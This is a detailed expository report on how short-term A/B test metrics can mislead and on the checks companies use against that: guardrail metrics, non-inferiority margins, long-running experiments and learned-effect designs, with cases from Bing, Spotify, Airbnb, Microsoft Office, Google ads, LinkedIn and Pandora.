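# Guardrail metrics, surrogate metrics, long-term holdouts and surveys as checks on misleading short-term metrics

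## How a short-term metric can mislead an online experiment

Companies that run large websites and apps decide most product changes by experiment. In an A/B test, or online controlled experiment, they give a changed version of the product to a random group of users, leave the others with the existing version, and compare the two groups over a few days or weeks. This is a good way to learn how a change affects users' behaviour during the test, but companies usually care about longer-term goals, such as whether customers still use the product next year. Proxy divergence occurs when a change raises the metrics measured in a short test but fails to improve the long-term goal or harms it.

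### The Bing bug

The standard example comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe an experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set share of all searches and revenue per search as top-level goals, so the broken version appeared to be a success.

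When a search engine returns bad results, people type more queries to find what they want, and they click on more advertisements because the advertisements look better by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which increases revenue for a while until customers go elsewhere.

To find a better yardstick they split the number of queries Bing receives in a month into three factors:

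distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A plain count of queries includes both return visits and repeated attempts at the same task, and the bug produced many repeated attempts. Users per month can't be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Distinct queries per session may fall because people found their answer sooner or because they gave up, so Kohavi and colleagues want it lower only if people still complete their task. They instead aim to raise sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. This metric became a key part of Bing's criterion for success.

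The bug was in an experiment, so this divergence was found before any launch. It was an easy case because the results were very poor and the cause was a fault. A deliberate change that made results slightly worse would have moved the same numbers in the same direction, but there would have been no bug to report.

Companies still present rising query counts as good news. Google's head of Search, Reid (2025), wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that people were happier with the company's AI search features and were "searching more than ever". Google may well have separate evidence that people were happier, but by Bing's reasoning, the increase in searches does not support that claim.

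### What an A/B test can detect

The treatment effect is the difference a change makes to a metric. An A/B test estimates it as the average in the treatment group minus the average in the control group, often as a percentage of the control average. Random assignment makes this a causal estimate. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Dirty Dozen* that holidays, competitors' moves and other launches affect both groups equally, so any consistent difference between them must come from the change.

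Some difference between the groups will appear by chance even if the change does nothing. A significance test calculates the p-value, which is how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear if the change had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. About one metric in twenty will therefore pass the test even when the change has no effect, and most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics per experiment. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Bing experiment in which a key satisfaction metric that very few experiments improve went up with a p-value of 0.029. When Microsoft reran the experiment with twice the traffic, the improvement disappeared.

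The opposite error is to miss a real effect. Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and Dmitriev and colleagues recommend at least 80%. In an experiment on the MSN home page, page views per user rose by 0.5%, a meaningful amount for a site of that size, but the result was not significant. The uncertainty was about 5% either way, and the test had 80% power only for changes of 7.8% or more. It could just as easily have missed a serious drop in page views. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), an account of how Microsoft tested a new model for its coding assistant, states that a non-significant result does not establish that two versions are equivalent.

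The width of the uncertainty on a percentage effect is roughly proportional to the metric's coefficient of variation (its spread divided by its mean) over the square root of the number of users, so halving the width takes four times as many users. Running a test longer adds users, but it hardly narrows the uncertainty for sessions per user. Kohavi and colleagues followed this metric for 31 days and found that its coefficient of variation grew about as fast as the square root of the number of users, so the ratio of the two changed by less than 10%. Detecting a small effect on sessions per user therefore requires more users per day rather than a longer test. This is awkward because the Bing bug is a reason to use that metric.

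### Proxies and the goals behind them

A company's north star metric is the long-term outcome it says it wants. Often this is some form of retention (whether users keep coming back), which platforms usually measure by counting daily or monthly active users. A proxy metric is a quantity, such as clicks or queries, that the company can measure quickly and believes tracks the goal. The overall evaluation criterion, or OEC, is the single metric or weighted combination of metrics by which the company judges whether a test succeeded. Experimenters build the OEC largely out of proxies because it must be measurable before the test ends. The Copilot teams, for example, track "recurring engagement", the proportion of users who accept a suggestion on at least two different days of an experiment, which is about as close as a test of a week or two can come to measuring retention.

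Experimenters use proxies because the north star can take too long to measure, and because it can be noisy even when it is available during the test. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examines 262 experiments on one platform whose north star was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it. Only about 10% of the variation in measured profit effects across experiments reflected real differences between the changes, compared with 76% for the median candidate proxy. Profit was the least reliable of all 70 metrics in the archive. The paper does not claim that this is true of every platform, but it argues that companies choose north stars for being slow and consequential, and that such outcomes are hard to measure over a short period. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) of Netflix proposes combining the two, with more weight on the north star as an experiment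 gains power and less as the proxy gets better.

Running many experiments adds to the pressure for quick answers. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They estimate that a platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Microsoft runs about 100,000 a year and Booking.com more than 25,000. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 16,871 live experiments and 4,781 launches for Search alone in 2023.

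Tests typically last from three days to three months, and shorter ones are more common. *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019), which draws on 13 organisations, reports that most experiments last two weeks or less, and the Copilot tests of 2026 ran for 5 to 14 days. The workshop participants all agreed that platforms care most about long-term business outcomes and that ordinary tests can't feasibly run long enough to observe them. Platforms instead measure the short-run effect and extrapolate from it.

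### Three ways the extrapolation fails

An effect can change in size without changing direction. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a four-week test in Microsoft's Edge browser of a one-time prompt asking people to add a favourite site to the new-tab page. Clicks on that part of the page rose by 2.07%. When the analysts looked separately at visits after the one on which people saw the prompt, they found no significant change. This is a novelty effect, in which people try something because it is new. The analysts noticed it before the team had put much work into more prompts like it.

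Effects can also start small and build as people learn, which for advertising can take a year or more. According to the workshop participants, when a social media platform changes its content ranking, the effect on daily active users may take around a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a seven-day test would show about 15% of it and a 14-day test about 28%. These percentages are illustrative, but they suggest how a standard test could miss a real loss of users because the loss is still too small to detect.

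Experimenters also see trends that are not there. Kohavi and colleagues plot four days of results from a test in which both groups had the same product. The measured effect climbs steadily from clearly negative towards zero, which a team could easily read as users warming to a feature. A drift in the first few days is weak evidence of anything, because early estimates are very noisy. Even with no true effect, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the range of uncertainty that applies after three weeks.

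An effect can also change sign over time. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports an experiment on a large commercial search engine, which Sigerson and colleagues identify as Microsoft's Bing. The experiment enrolled 2.2 million users and, for 47 days in early 2011, deliberately gave the treatment group an older, inferior ranking algorithm. Queries per session rose by more than 2% on the first day, a significant increase. Sessions per user, supposedly a safer metric, also rose for the first three days. It then declined, but the decline did not become statistically significant until almost two weeks in. A team that stopped the experiment after a week would have seen a clear rise in searching and no significant drop in visits.

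Song and colleagues then looked at roughly 5,000 people in each group who did not encounter the worst-affected searches until the third week or later. Those in the treatment group issued more queries than the control group for six or seven days after their first bad experience, then fewer in the following weeks. The researchers picked this subgroup after the experiment had ended, so the result is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it fits their explanation that people first try harder and then lose confidence.

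An early loss can also turn into a gain. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and Sigerson and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above that of a comparison group after three months. Such cases attract attention partly because they are unusual. Kohavi and colleagues could not find any Microsoft experiment in which novelty or slow learning had turned a significant effect in one direction into a significant effect in the other.

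Running a test for longer does not help if nobody measures the outcome that matters. In Bing's formula, Kohavi and colleagues assume that a better experience will bring in more users per month, which a controlled experiment cannot check. In the degraded-ranking experiment, affected users shifted towards easy queries, such as typing the name of a site they already meant to visit. Song and colleagues suggest that people may have taken their harder questions to a rival search engine, where Bing's logs would not show them. Short tests also over-represent very active users and can leave out people who happen not to open the product that week. Click logs do not record whether users were glad of the time they spent.

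### The checks, and when they give warning

Platforms use four main checks against these failures. A guardrail metric is one that a change must not worsen beyond a stated margin, even if the change improves the success metric. Long-running experiments and holdout groups keep some users on the old version for months or years, so the company can measure the lasting effect directly. A surrogate index combines several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one, which analysts compare between treatment and control. In satisfaction surveys, users report on their experience, which their behaviour may not reveal.

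The value of a warning depends on when it arrives. In the best case, the company notices the divergence before launch, as with the Bing bug. Otherwise, it may find out only after users have lived with the change for some time. A holdout group that starts at launch can't reveal the problem any earlier than that, however accurate its measurements. Sometimes the warning comes in time but decision-makers overrule it, as happened with OpenAI's 2025 update to its GPT-4o chat model. In some cases, nobody measures the outcome. These cases are the hardest to count because a company that never looked has no result to publish, and they usually become known only when an outsider or a former employee describes them.

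## Guardrail metrics: how they are chosen, tested and enforced

When the Bing bug raised queries and revenue, the experimenters needed a different metric to see the harm. Companies use guardrail metrics to make that kind of check routine. Before an experiment starts, the company chooses the guardrails and sets a margin for each. Software then compares those metrics between the treatment and control groups, alerts the team to a drop and, in some systems, ends the experiment.

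### Choosing the metrics

Most companies start with a list of guardrail metrics that applies to every experiment. Microsoft recommends computing the same core metrics in every test, so that a team working on one part of a product can detect damage to another. Dmitriev and colleagues give page load time as the usual guardrail for Bing and the MSN home page. Almost any new feature slows a page slightly, so the teams accept small increases in load time and generally rule out large ones.

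Spotify has company-wide guardrails, such as app stability and core engagement, and local ones for the part of the app a team is changing. Rydberg (2026) writes in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* that the company's experimentation platform applies both automatically. This matters when many teams change the same screen. In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen, and according to Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, they shared a set of guardrails that no single team could skip.

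Local guardrails are often counter-metrics, which should fall if a team is raising its success metric in the wrong way. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, describes a team that redesigns a "Recommended For You" section. Engagement with the section may rise only because people have stopped browsing "Best Sellers", so the team makes engagement with "Best Sellers" a guardrail. In an online grocery, a faster checkout with a short list of items may lead to more purchases but smaller ones, so the average amount spent needs a guardrail. In both cases, someone has to foresee how the success metric might mislead the team.

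Even a well-chosen counter-metric can mislead when it is an average. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Bing test of a new system for auctioning and placing ads, meant to raise revenue while showing about the same number of ads. Revenue rose by 2.3% and ads per page fell by 0.6%, so the change seemed to have met both aims. But people often click a search result and then press the back button, which reloads the results page. On these reloaded pages the number of ads fell by 2.3%, while on the original pages, which Bing considered more important, it rose by 0.3%. The analysts had to split the average to see, before launch, that the change had not kept advertising steady.

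Data-quality metrics check the experiment itself. One of the most useful is the ratio of users in the two groups. If it differs from the planned ratio by more than chance would explain, something has removed users selectively and the comparison is usually invalid. MSN once lengthened its home-page slideshow from 12 to 16 slides, and engagement appeared to fall. The treatment group also had fewer users than expected. The extra slides had made some people so active that MSN's filter classified them as bots and discarded their data. After engineers adjusted the filter, the same change showed a large increase in engagement.

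Guardrails can also raise false alarms when a change alters which events go into an average. In another MSN test, links opened in a new browser tab, and the home page's load time appeared to worsen by 8.32%. Users in the control group returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's cache. Those in the treatment group still had the page open in its old tab, so they made fewer of these fast reloads, which raised the average load time.

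Retention a year from now would be an excellent guardrail, but a company can't measure it during a test. *Experiments with Predictive Long Term Guardrail Metrics* (2022) describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft instead uses forecasts of each user's retention and revenue, which makes the quality of the guardrail depend on the accuracy of the forecast.

### Setting the margin

The non-inferiority margin is the largest deterioration a company will accept in a guardrail metric. With a 1% margin on sales, a team launches a change only if it has evidence that sales have not fallen by more than 1%. The idea comes from clinical trials. *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019), from the online clothing retailer Stitch Fix, borrows medical regulators' rule that the margin should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

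Schultzberg thinks the main benefit of setting a margin is that it forces a team to say how much of one metric it would give up to improve another. The team has to do this before seeing the results. Otherwise, Rydberg warns, people will find a way to explain away every regression.

Teams also have a reason to choose a loose margin, which is that a tight one takes far more users. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is

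n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where σ is the metric's standard deviation and d is the margin in the metric's own units. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5% significance, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. Suppose that users average 10 sessions during a test, with a standard deviation of 12. A 1% margin is 0.1 sessions, so n = 2 × 144 × 6.18 / 0.01, or about 178,000 users per group. Halving the margin to 0.5% raises this to about 712,000, while doubling it to 2% lowers it to about 45,000. A team with 45,000 users per group can therefore have a properly powered test simply by deciding that a 2% loss is acceptable.

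Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) point out in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that if a guardrail's margin is loose and the experiment is large, the metric can be statistically significantly worse than in the control group and still be within its margin. Spotify therefore also checks every guardrail for any statistically significant drop, however small.

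### Failing to find harm and ruling it out

There are two ways to test a guardrail. In an inferiority test, the change passes unless the metric shows a significant drop. A non-inferiority test assumes that the metric has fallen by at least a chosen margin, and the change passes only if the data rule out a drop that large.

Suppose the confidence interval for a guardrail, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 4% loss to a 3% gain. The change passes an inferiority test because the interval includes zero, but it fails a non-inferiority test with a 1% margin because the loss could well be larger than 1%. Small experiments produce wide intervals, so the less data a team collects, the more likely a harmful change is to pass an inferiority test.

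The sessions example shows how large this effect is. The table gives the chance of passing each test at 5% significance, with a 1% margin for the non-inferiority test.

| Users per group | Change that costs 1%: passes inferiority test | Change that costs 1%: passes non-inferiority test | Harmless change: passes non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 5% | 15% |
| 50,000 | 63% | 5% | 37% |
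| 178,000 | 20% | 5% | 80% |

A harmless change passes the inferiority test 95% of the time at any sample size. When an experiment is underpowered, an inferiority test can miss real harm without the team noticing. A non-inferiority test can instead block good changes, which gives the team a reason to collect more data. The MSN home-page experiment had adequate power only for changes of 7.8% or more, so it would probably have passed an inferiority test even if page views had fallen by 3%.

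Schultzberg agrees that non-inferiority tests give better protection but defends inferiority tests for beginners because these tests don't require them to set a margin or recruit more users. He writes that most Spotify teams are ready to switch after a few months, and that almost all use non-inferiority tests within a year. His defence is reasonable if the alternative is to have no guardrails.

Spotify uses inferiority tests for more than just beginners' experiments. According to Schultzberg and colleagues, the company automatically adds certain important business metrics to experiments and gives them inferiority tests, because experimenters then have nothing to configure. They acknowledge that the absence of a significant drop is not evidence of safety, and present the arrangement as a compromise that will detect major regressions. Some of the company's most important metrics therefore get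 the more lenient test, unless a team also lists them as guardrails with margins.

### Several guardrails at once

Spotify's platform recommends launching a change only if all of these conditions hold:

- at least one success metric is significantly better;
- every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test;
- no success metric, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse;
- no data-quality test has failed.

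Each additional guardrail gives a harmless change another chance to fail. If the change has an 80% chance of passing each guardrail and the guardrails are independent, its chance of passing all of them is 33% for five guardrails (0.8⁵) and about 11% for ten (0.8¹⁰). Independence is the worst case here. When Schultzberg and colleagues simulated five guardrails that were almost perfectly correlated, a harmless change passed them all 77% of the time. Real guardrails will usually fall between these two cases.

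Experimenters with many metrics usually require stronger evidence for each one, since every success metric adds another chance of a false positive. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that guardrails don't need this correction. A harmful change has to pass all the guardrails to be launched, so adding more of them doesn't make its launch more likely. However, the team does have to raise the power of each test. If it has G guardrails and accepts a probability β of rejecting a good change, each test needs a power of about 1 − β/(G + 1). For ten guardrails and a β of 20%, this is 98.2%. In the sessions example, this raises the number of users needed per group from 178,000 to about 402,000.

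In simulations with five success metrics and five guardrails, repeated 100,000 times, a genuinely good change passed Spotify's rule 26% of the time without any correction, 32% with the usual correction for significance, and 86% with the power correction. These rates are for the case where all the metrics were independent.

Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to include some metrics as guardrails because the required sample is too large. The metrics they leave out will tend to be noisy. Bing's sessions per user is a likely example, since running a test for longer hardly improves its precision. A team may still look at an excluded metric when deciding whether to launch, but nobody will have calculated the chance of missing a loss.

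Spotify's inferiority tests also become less sensitive as their number grows, because the platform divides its allowed false-alarm rate among them. In the simulations, 14 inferiority and data-quality tests shared a 5% rate, leaving about 0.36% for each. At that level, a sessions experiment with 178,000 users per group would detect a true 1% loss about 40% of the time, compared with 80% for a single test at 5%.

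### Small losses across many launches

A change that lowers sessions by 0.1% is well within a 1% margin. With 178,000 users per group, it would pass the non-inferiority test about 72% of the time, not much less often than a harmless change. A hundred such launches would lower sessions by about 9.5% (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), and Google makes thousands of launches a year in Search alone. Testing every launch against a 0.1% margin would take almost 18 million users per group.

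This calculation assumes that every launch slightly lowers the guardrail metric. In practice, some launches will raise it and offset part of the loss. The losses still may not cancel out, because teams select changes for their effect on the success metric. If a product can gain clicks at the expense of return visits, for example, many of the winning changes will do so. Rydberg describes small regressions compounding in this way but doesn't give a measured case. A guardrail on one experiment can't measure the total loss, which is one reason companies withhold many launches at once from a holdout group.

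### Monitoring, stopping and escalating

Companies check for serious harm while an experiment is still running, but each check is another chance of a false alarm. With an ordinary 5% test, ten evenly spaced checks produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Sequential tests compensate by requiring stronger evidence at each check. In their simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues checked for deterioration ten times but tested for success and non-inferiority only once, at the end. This makes sense because stopping early for harm protects users, whereas stopping early for an apparent success makes the team more likely to launch something useless.

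Airbnb has automated this first line of defence in a system called Safe Deploys. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, describes how the system introduces a change to users in stages and monitors it for the first 24 hours. If a metric drops by more than 20%, with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less, the system ends the experiment immediately. Previously, nearly a quarter of Airbnb's teams had increased exposure by hand and checked performance metrics at each step, which often missed significant harm that wasn't visually obvious. A year after Airbnb turned Safe Deploys on by default, teams had used it for more than 85% of experiment starts, and Lin and colleagues credit it with helping to prevent "dozens of incidents". A 20% fall in a day usually means that something is broken, and a change that gradually puts people off would be very unlikely to trigger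 the system.

Airbnb has a separate system for subtler conflicts between teams. A fraud team, for instance, may improve its own numbers while reducing bookings. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) reports company data scientist Tatiana Xifara's account of the system's three rules. The impact rule escalates an experiment if a metric falls by more than a threshold, t. The power rule requires enough data to bring the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, below a fraction of t, such as 0.8t. The third rule covers especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, and escalates an experiment for any statistically significant drop, however small.

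These rules need less data than a non-inferiority test, but they are also less strict. In the sessions example with a threshold of 1%, about 45,000 users per group would satisfy the power rule, a quarter of the 178,000 needed before. If the true loss is exactly 1%, however, the estimated loss will be below the threshold half the time and the impact rule will not trigger, whereas a non-inferiority test lets such a change through only 5% of the time. The rule for significant drops helps only in bigger experiments, because at this sample size a drop would have to be larger than t to be significant.

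Airbnb can also raise t for experiments that include a smaller share of its users, so that they don't have to run much longer than others. This is reasonable if the finished feature will reach only those users. But if the feature is intended for everyone, raising t holds it to a looser standard only because fewer users were included in the trial.

When an experiment triggers a rule, the affected teams review it. InfoQ reports that Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month and that the company eventually stopped about five of them. The other 20 presumably included false alarms and trade-offs that the reviewers considered worthwhile, but the totals don't show how many correct warnings the reviewers overruled.

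Microsoft Office combines guardrails with a gradual release. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how a new version goes first to its developers and volunteers, then to other employees, then to outsiders who have opted in and finally to the general public, with an A/B test at each stage. The first two stages may have only hundreds or thousands of users, so teams look for guardrail metrics that worsen by 10% or more within about a week. In the third stage, teams can detect changes of around 3% in guardrail metrics. Tests on the public last at least two to four weeks and are usually designed to detect changes of 0.5% or less. The system alerts staff when a metric crosses a threshold, and teams can set it to stop a very harmful release automatically. Dmitriev and colleagues add that Microsoft has also set up automatic shutdowns for unexpectedly large improvements, because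 these often result from faults.

At Spotify, a failed guardrail leads to a recommendation against launch, but people make the decision. They may reasonably accept a small loss for a large gain. They also need discretion because a guardrail may fail even when the change is good, as when a safety feature reduces engagement.

### How much of this is proxy divergence?

Rydberg writes on the blog of Confidence, the experimentation platform that Spotify sells, that Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions. The article's text defines the figure more broadly than its headline does, as the share of changes that "either didn't improve the target metric or degraded something else that mattered". The 42% therefore includes changes that had no effect, which a company with no guardrails might also have dropped. In its definition of guardrail metrics, Spotify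 also says that the figure includes experiments in which the success metric did not improve. Yet about six weeks earlier, in *The Real ROI of Experimentation*, Rydberg (2026) presented the same 42% as experiments that teams decided not to ship after guardrails had detected problems.

The 42% is best read as an upper limit on harmful changes caught by guardrails, and the share that involved proxy divergence could be much smaller. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that, in the two divisions that run most of the company's experiments, about 12% of experiments produce a winning change and about 64% produce "learning". Learning includes wins, detected regressions and null results from experiments with enough power. Regressions and informative null results therefore make up about 52%, but the article doesn't say how they divide. Many of these experiments test system updates and new infrastructure,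 which engineers don't expect to improve anything for users. Spotify lists slower loading, more crashes and heavier network use as the typical risks of such work.

Xia and colleagues examined hundreds of Microsoft Office releases from 2018 and found significant movement in guardrail metrics in 35% of the tests on employees and about 30% of the later tests. In the employee tests, 79% of these movements appeared within three days. The figures include improvements as well as losses, and some of the movements will be due to chance, even with the strict p-value threshold of 0.01. For example, a release with 20 independent guardrails would have an 18% chance of at least one false signal. The guardrails that Xia and colleagues name are mostly crashes, hangs and load times, and most of the movements in the employee tests were between 10% and 50%. Large effects on such metrics within three days look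 like software faults.

None of the three companies has published how many of its catches were faults and how many were proxy divergence. The metrics they describe, the size of the drops they look for and the speed of the alarms suggest that most were faults. Catching a crash early is valuable, but a high catch rate for faults is weak evidence of how often guardrails would expose a change that works properly but makes the product worse.

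Xia and colleagues describe a test in which Word on Android phones opened documents in a "mobile view" that made editing easier. Most users who sent feedback liked it, and one of the main success metrics was about 2.5% higher. But engagement rose only among people who created or edited a document, about 30% of the total, and fell among those who only read documents. A counter-metric, the number of times people switched out of the default view within five seconds of opening a document, also rose by 13%. The Word team noticed the problem before releasing the feature to everyone and redesigned it to use the mobile view only for documents that a person had previously closed in that view.

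Microsoft also noticed the divergence before launch in a test on the MSN home page, but not through its retention and satisfaction metrics. Dmitriev and colleagues report that the test replaced a link to the Outlook.com website with a button that opened the desktop mail program. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button beside it by 27%. Retention and satisfaction did not change significantly, so the new button would have passed an inferiority test on either. The analysts investigated because the gain seemed implausibly large, and found that clicks on the mail button were falling rapidly from day to day. They concluded that people were clicking repeatedly because they expected the website to open, and perhaps trying the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked. Microsoft stopped the experiment halfway through.

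Even a large experiment with well-chosen guardrails can miss harm that takes time to develop. For example, Bing tried a worse ranking algorithm in 2011, and an inferiority test on sessions per user would not have flagged it after one week.

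## Experiments on one change that run for months or years

A guardrail on return visits misses users who haven't yet started to leave, so the natural remedy is to run the experiment longer, though extra time alone is not enough. According to Sigerson and colleagues, at least seven platforms run some single-feature experiments for three months or more. Google's search advertising group had to redesign the experiment before it could learn much from a longer run.

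### Why a longer test is not enough

Random assignment does not protect a test against holidays or competitors' moves that alter the treatment effect. Suppose a search engine shows extra ads to the treatment group, and the clickthrough rate (CTR, or clicks per ad shown) immediately drops by 10% because the extra ads are less relevant. Over three months, users also tire of the ads, which lowers CTR by another 1%. If advertisers meanwhile supply better ads for Christmas, the drop caused by lower relevance may shrink to 8%. The measured gap goes from 10% to about 9%, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that users were getting used to the ads when they were tiring of them.

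Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that they found it "basically impossible" to correct for such shifts with statistics. Too many things could change the immediate effect, including seasons and updates to the ad-serving system, and the slow change in users was small by comparison. A model that accounted for all of this would have needed so many assumptions that few people would have trusted it for a major business decision. Their solution, published in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), was a better experimental design.

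### Measuring what users have learned

Google wanted to measure ads blindness, in which people become less inclined to click on ads because of the ads they have seen before, and its opposite, ads sightedness. The basic design has three periods. In the pre-period, both groups get the existing product, A, and analysts check that the groups behave alike. In the treatment period, which can last several months, one group gets the changed product, B. In the post-period, both groups get A again. Because everyone now sees the same product in the same market, any remaining difference must come from what months of B did to the users:

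learned effect = (CTR of former B group − CTR of control group) / CTR of control group

If control users click on 2.00% of ads in the post-period and former B users click on 1.96%, the learned effect is −2%. The long-term effect of launching B is roughly the learned effect plus the immediate effect.

The main drawback is that the result arrives only after the treatment has ended. Former B users also start readjusting to A, so the effect can fade while analysts are measuring it. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) followed Spotify users after an experiment with personalised podcast recommendations and found that large effects on listening shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. The recommendations had apparently not created a lasting habit, but a post-period cannot show whether the gain would have lasted if Spotify had kept them.

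To follow learning while it happens, Google adds a group that it re-randomises daily. Its experiments identify users by cookies, small files stored in the browser. Each day, software draws a new random sample from a large pool of cookies and shows it B for that day only. These people had A on almost every other day, so their habits are those of control users. A fixed group gets B every day. On any given day, both groups see the same product, and the difference between them is again the learned effect:

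learned effect on day t = (CTR of fixed group − CTR of daily group) / CTR of daily group

Google calls this the cookie-cookie-day comparison. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) adapted it by using members' accounts instead of cookies. About a million members saw a given density of ads all the time, while a pool of about 50 million saw it only 0.42% of the time. The pool had to be large because its activity at that density was equivalent to that of only about 210,000 members.

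Both designs work best when the product treats everyone alike. A recommendation system that has served someone under B for three months has also learned about that person. The comparison then mixes changes in the user with changes in what the system shows them.

### The learning curve

Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the learned effect for ten changes to Google's ad load and ranking. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level each time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted the data reasonably well. Such a curve has the form

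L(t) = L × (1 − e^(−λt))

where L(t) is the learned effect on day t, L is its final size and λ is the learning rate. The half-life, h, is the time the effect takes to reach half its final size, and equals 0.693/λ. The share of the final effect present on day t is therefore 1 − 2^(−t/h).

With a half-life of 30 days, the share on day 14 is 1 − 2^(−14/30), or about 28%. A team that measures a learned loss of 0.5% on day 14 should expect a final loss of about 1.8%. However, scaling up the estimate also scales up its error, so an uncertainty of ±0.3 percentage points becomes about ±1.1 points in the forecast.

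| Day of measurement | Half-life of 15 days | Half-life of 30 days | Half-life of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28% | 15% | 5% |
| 14 | 48% | 28% | 10% |
| 30 | 75% | 50% | 21% |
| 90 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

The forecast also depends heavily on the half-life. If it were 90 days instead of 30, the same 0.5% loss on day 14 would imply a final loss of 4.9%. Google's long-term studies usually applied the treatment for about three months. In that time, most of the effect would appear if the half-life were one month, but only half would appear if it were three months. Sigerson and colleagues quote the 2015 paper as reporting that learned effects in mobile ad studies were still increasing after many weeks. They also cite a YouTube experiment that made home-page recommendations more varied. The resulting increase in daily viewers was still growing after more than four months.

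### How Google came to show fewer ads

Yan and colleagues adapt a formula from Google that helps explain why extra ads can raise revenue and then lower it:

revenue = sessions × ads shown per session × clicks per ad × price per click

Showing 10% more ads raises the second factor immediately. Suppose that clicks per ad fall by 5% because the added ads are less relevant. Revenue is then up by 4.5%, and a two-week test looks like a success. If users later become 3% less inclined to click and visit 2% less often, revenue ends up 0.7% below where it started. These numbers are invented, but they show that a few small losses can turn a short-term gain into a loss.

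*Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about Google's paper, explains why showing more ads lowers their average quality. The search engine has to go further down its list of available ads, so the average ad gets worse and people gradually stop looking at them. The Google researchers likewise found that blindness and sightedness depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, including the ads' relevance and the pages they led to.

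Google's team built a model to predict learning without running a new three-month study each time. It used short-term measures of ad quality to predict how users' willingness to click would eventually change. Each data point for the model was a whole long-term study, so even Google had very few of them. Several studies had also tested similar changes, so checking the model against near-copies of the data used to build it could easily overstate its accuracy. The team therefore kept similar studies together when checking the model and preferred simple models that people could interpret. The predictions worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ad system but not for changes to the user interface, which were much harder to model. Google then used the model to build an OEC that accounted for long-term effects in its ad experiments.

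Two major decisions followed. In 2011, Google changed the formula that decides which search ads appear and in what order, to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. Later, it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. In *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, Gwern quotes the 2015 paper's description of one of these mobile cuts. Google gave the lighter ad load to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks, and compared each group with users who still had the old load. CTR jumped when a group switched, then kept rising. It had risen further in groups that switched earlier, so Google could separate learning from the immediate improvement.

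In both cases, the policy was already live when the experiments revealed its harm. According to the same paper, Google had previously had no way to measure long-term effects on users and had relied on short-term satisfaction metrics. The size of the mobile reduction suggests how far relying on those metrics had left the ad load from what Google later thought best.

There is less evidence on revenue than on clicks. The researchers estimated that the long-term effect of the mobile cuts would be positive, but Gwern points out that the paper doesn't report how many users the old ad load had driven away. More ads also don't always harm users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on a search engine in which people shown more ads were more satisfied than those shown fewer.

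### Ad load on Pandora and LinkedIn

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a much longer trial at the internet radio service Pandora. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned listeners to three, four or six interruptions an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per interruption. Each of the nine combinations went to 1% of listeners, and another 10% formed a control group with the usual four interruptions an hour and 1.5 ads per interruption. Listeners kept the same assignment for 21 months, and new users were added to the groups as they joined Pandora. Almost 35 million people took part.

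The number of ads differed less between groups than planned, because Pandora didn't always have an ad to fill a slot and applied the experiment only in its mobile apps. The heaviest schedule allowed four times as many ads as the lightest but delivered only 84% more per hour. The gap also widened in December, when advertisers bought more slots, and narrowed in January. Google's researchers had found this kind of seasonal shift in treatment hard to correct for. Goli and colleagues handled it by estimating the effect per ad actually delivered, using only the differences that random assignment had created.

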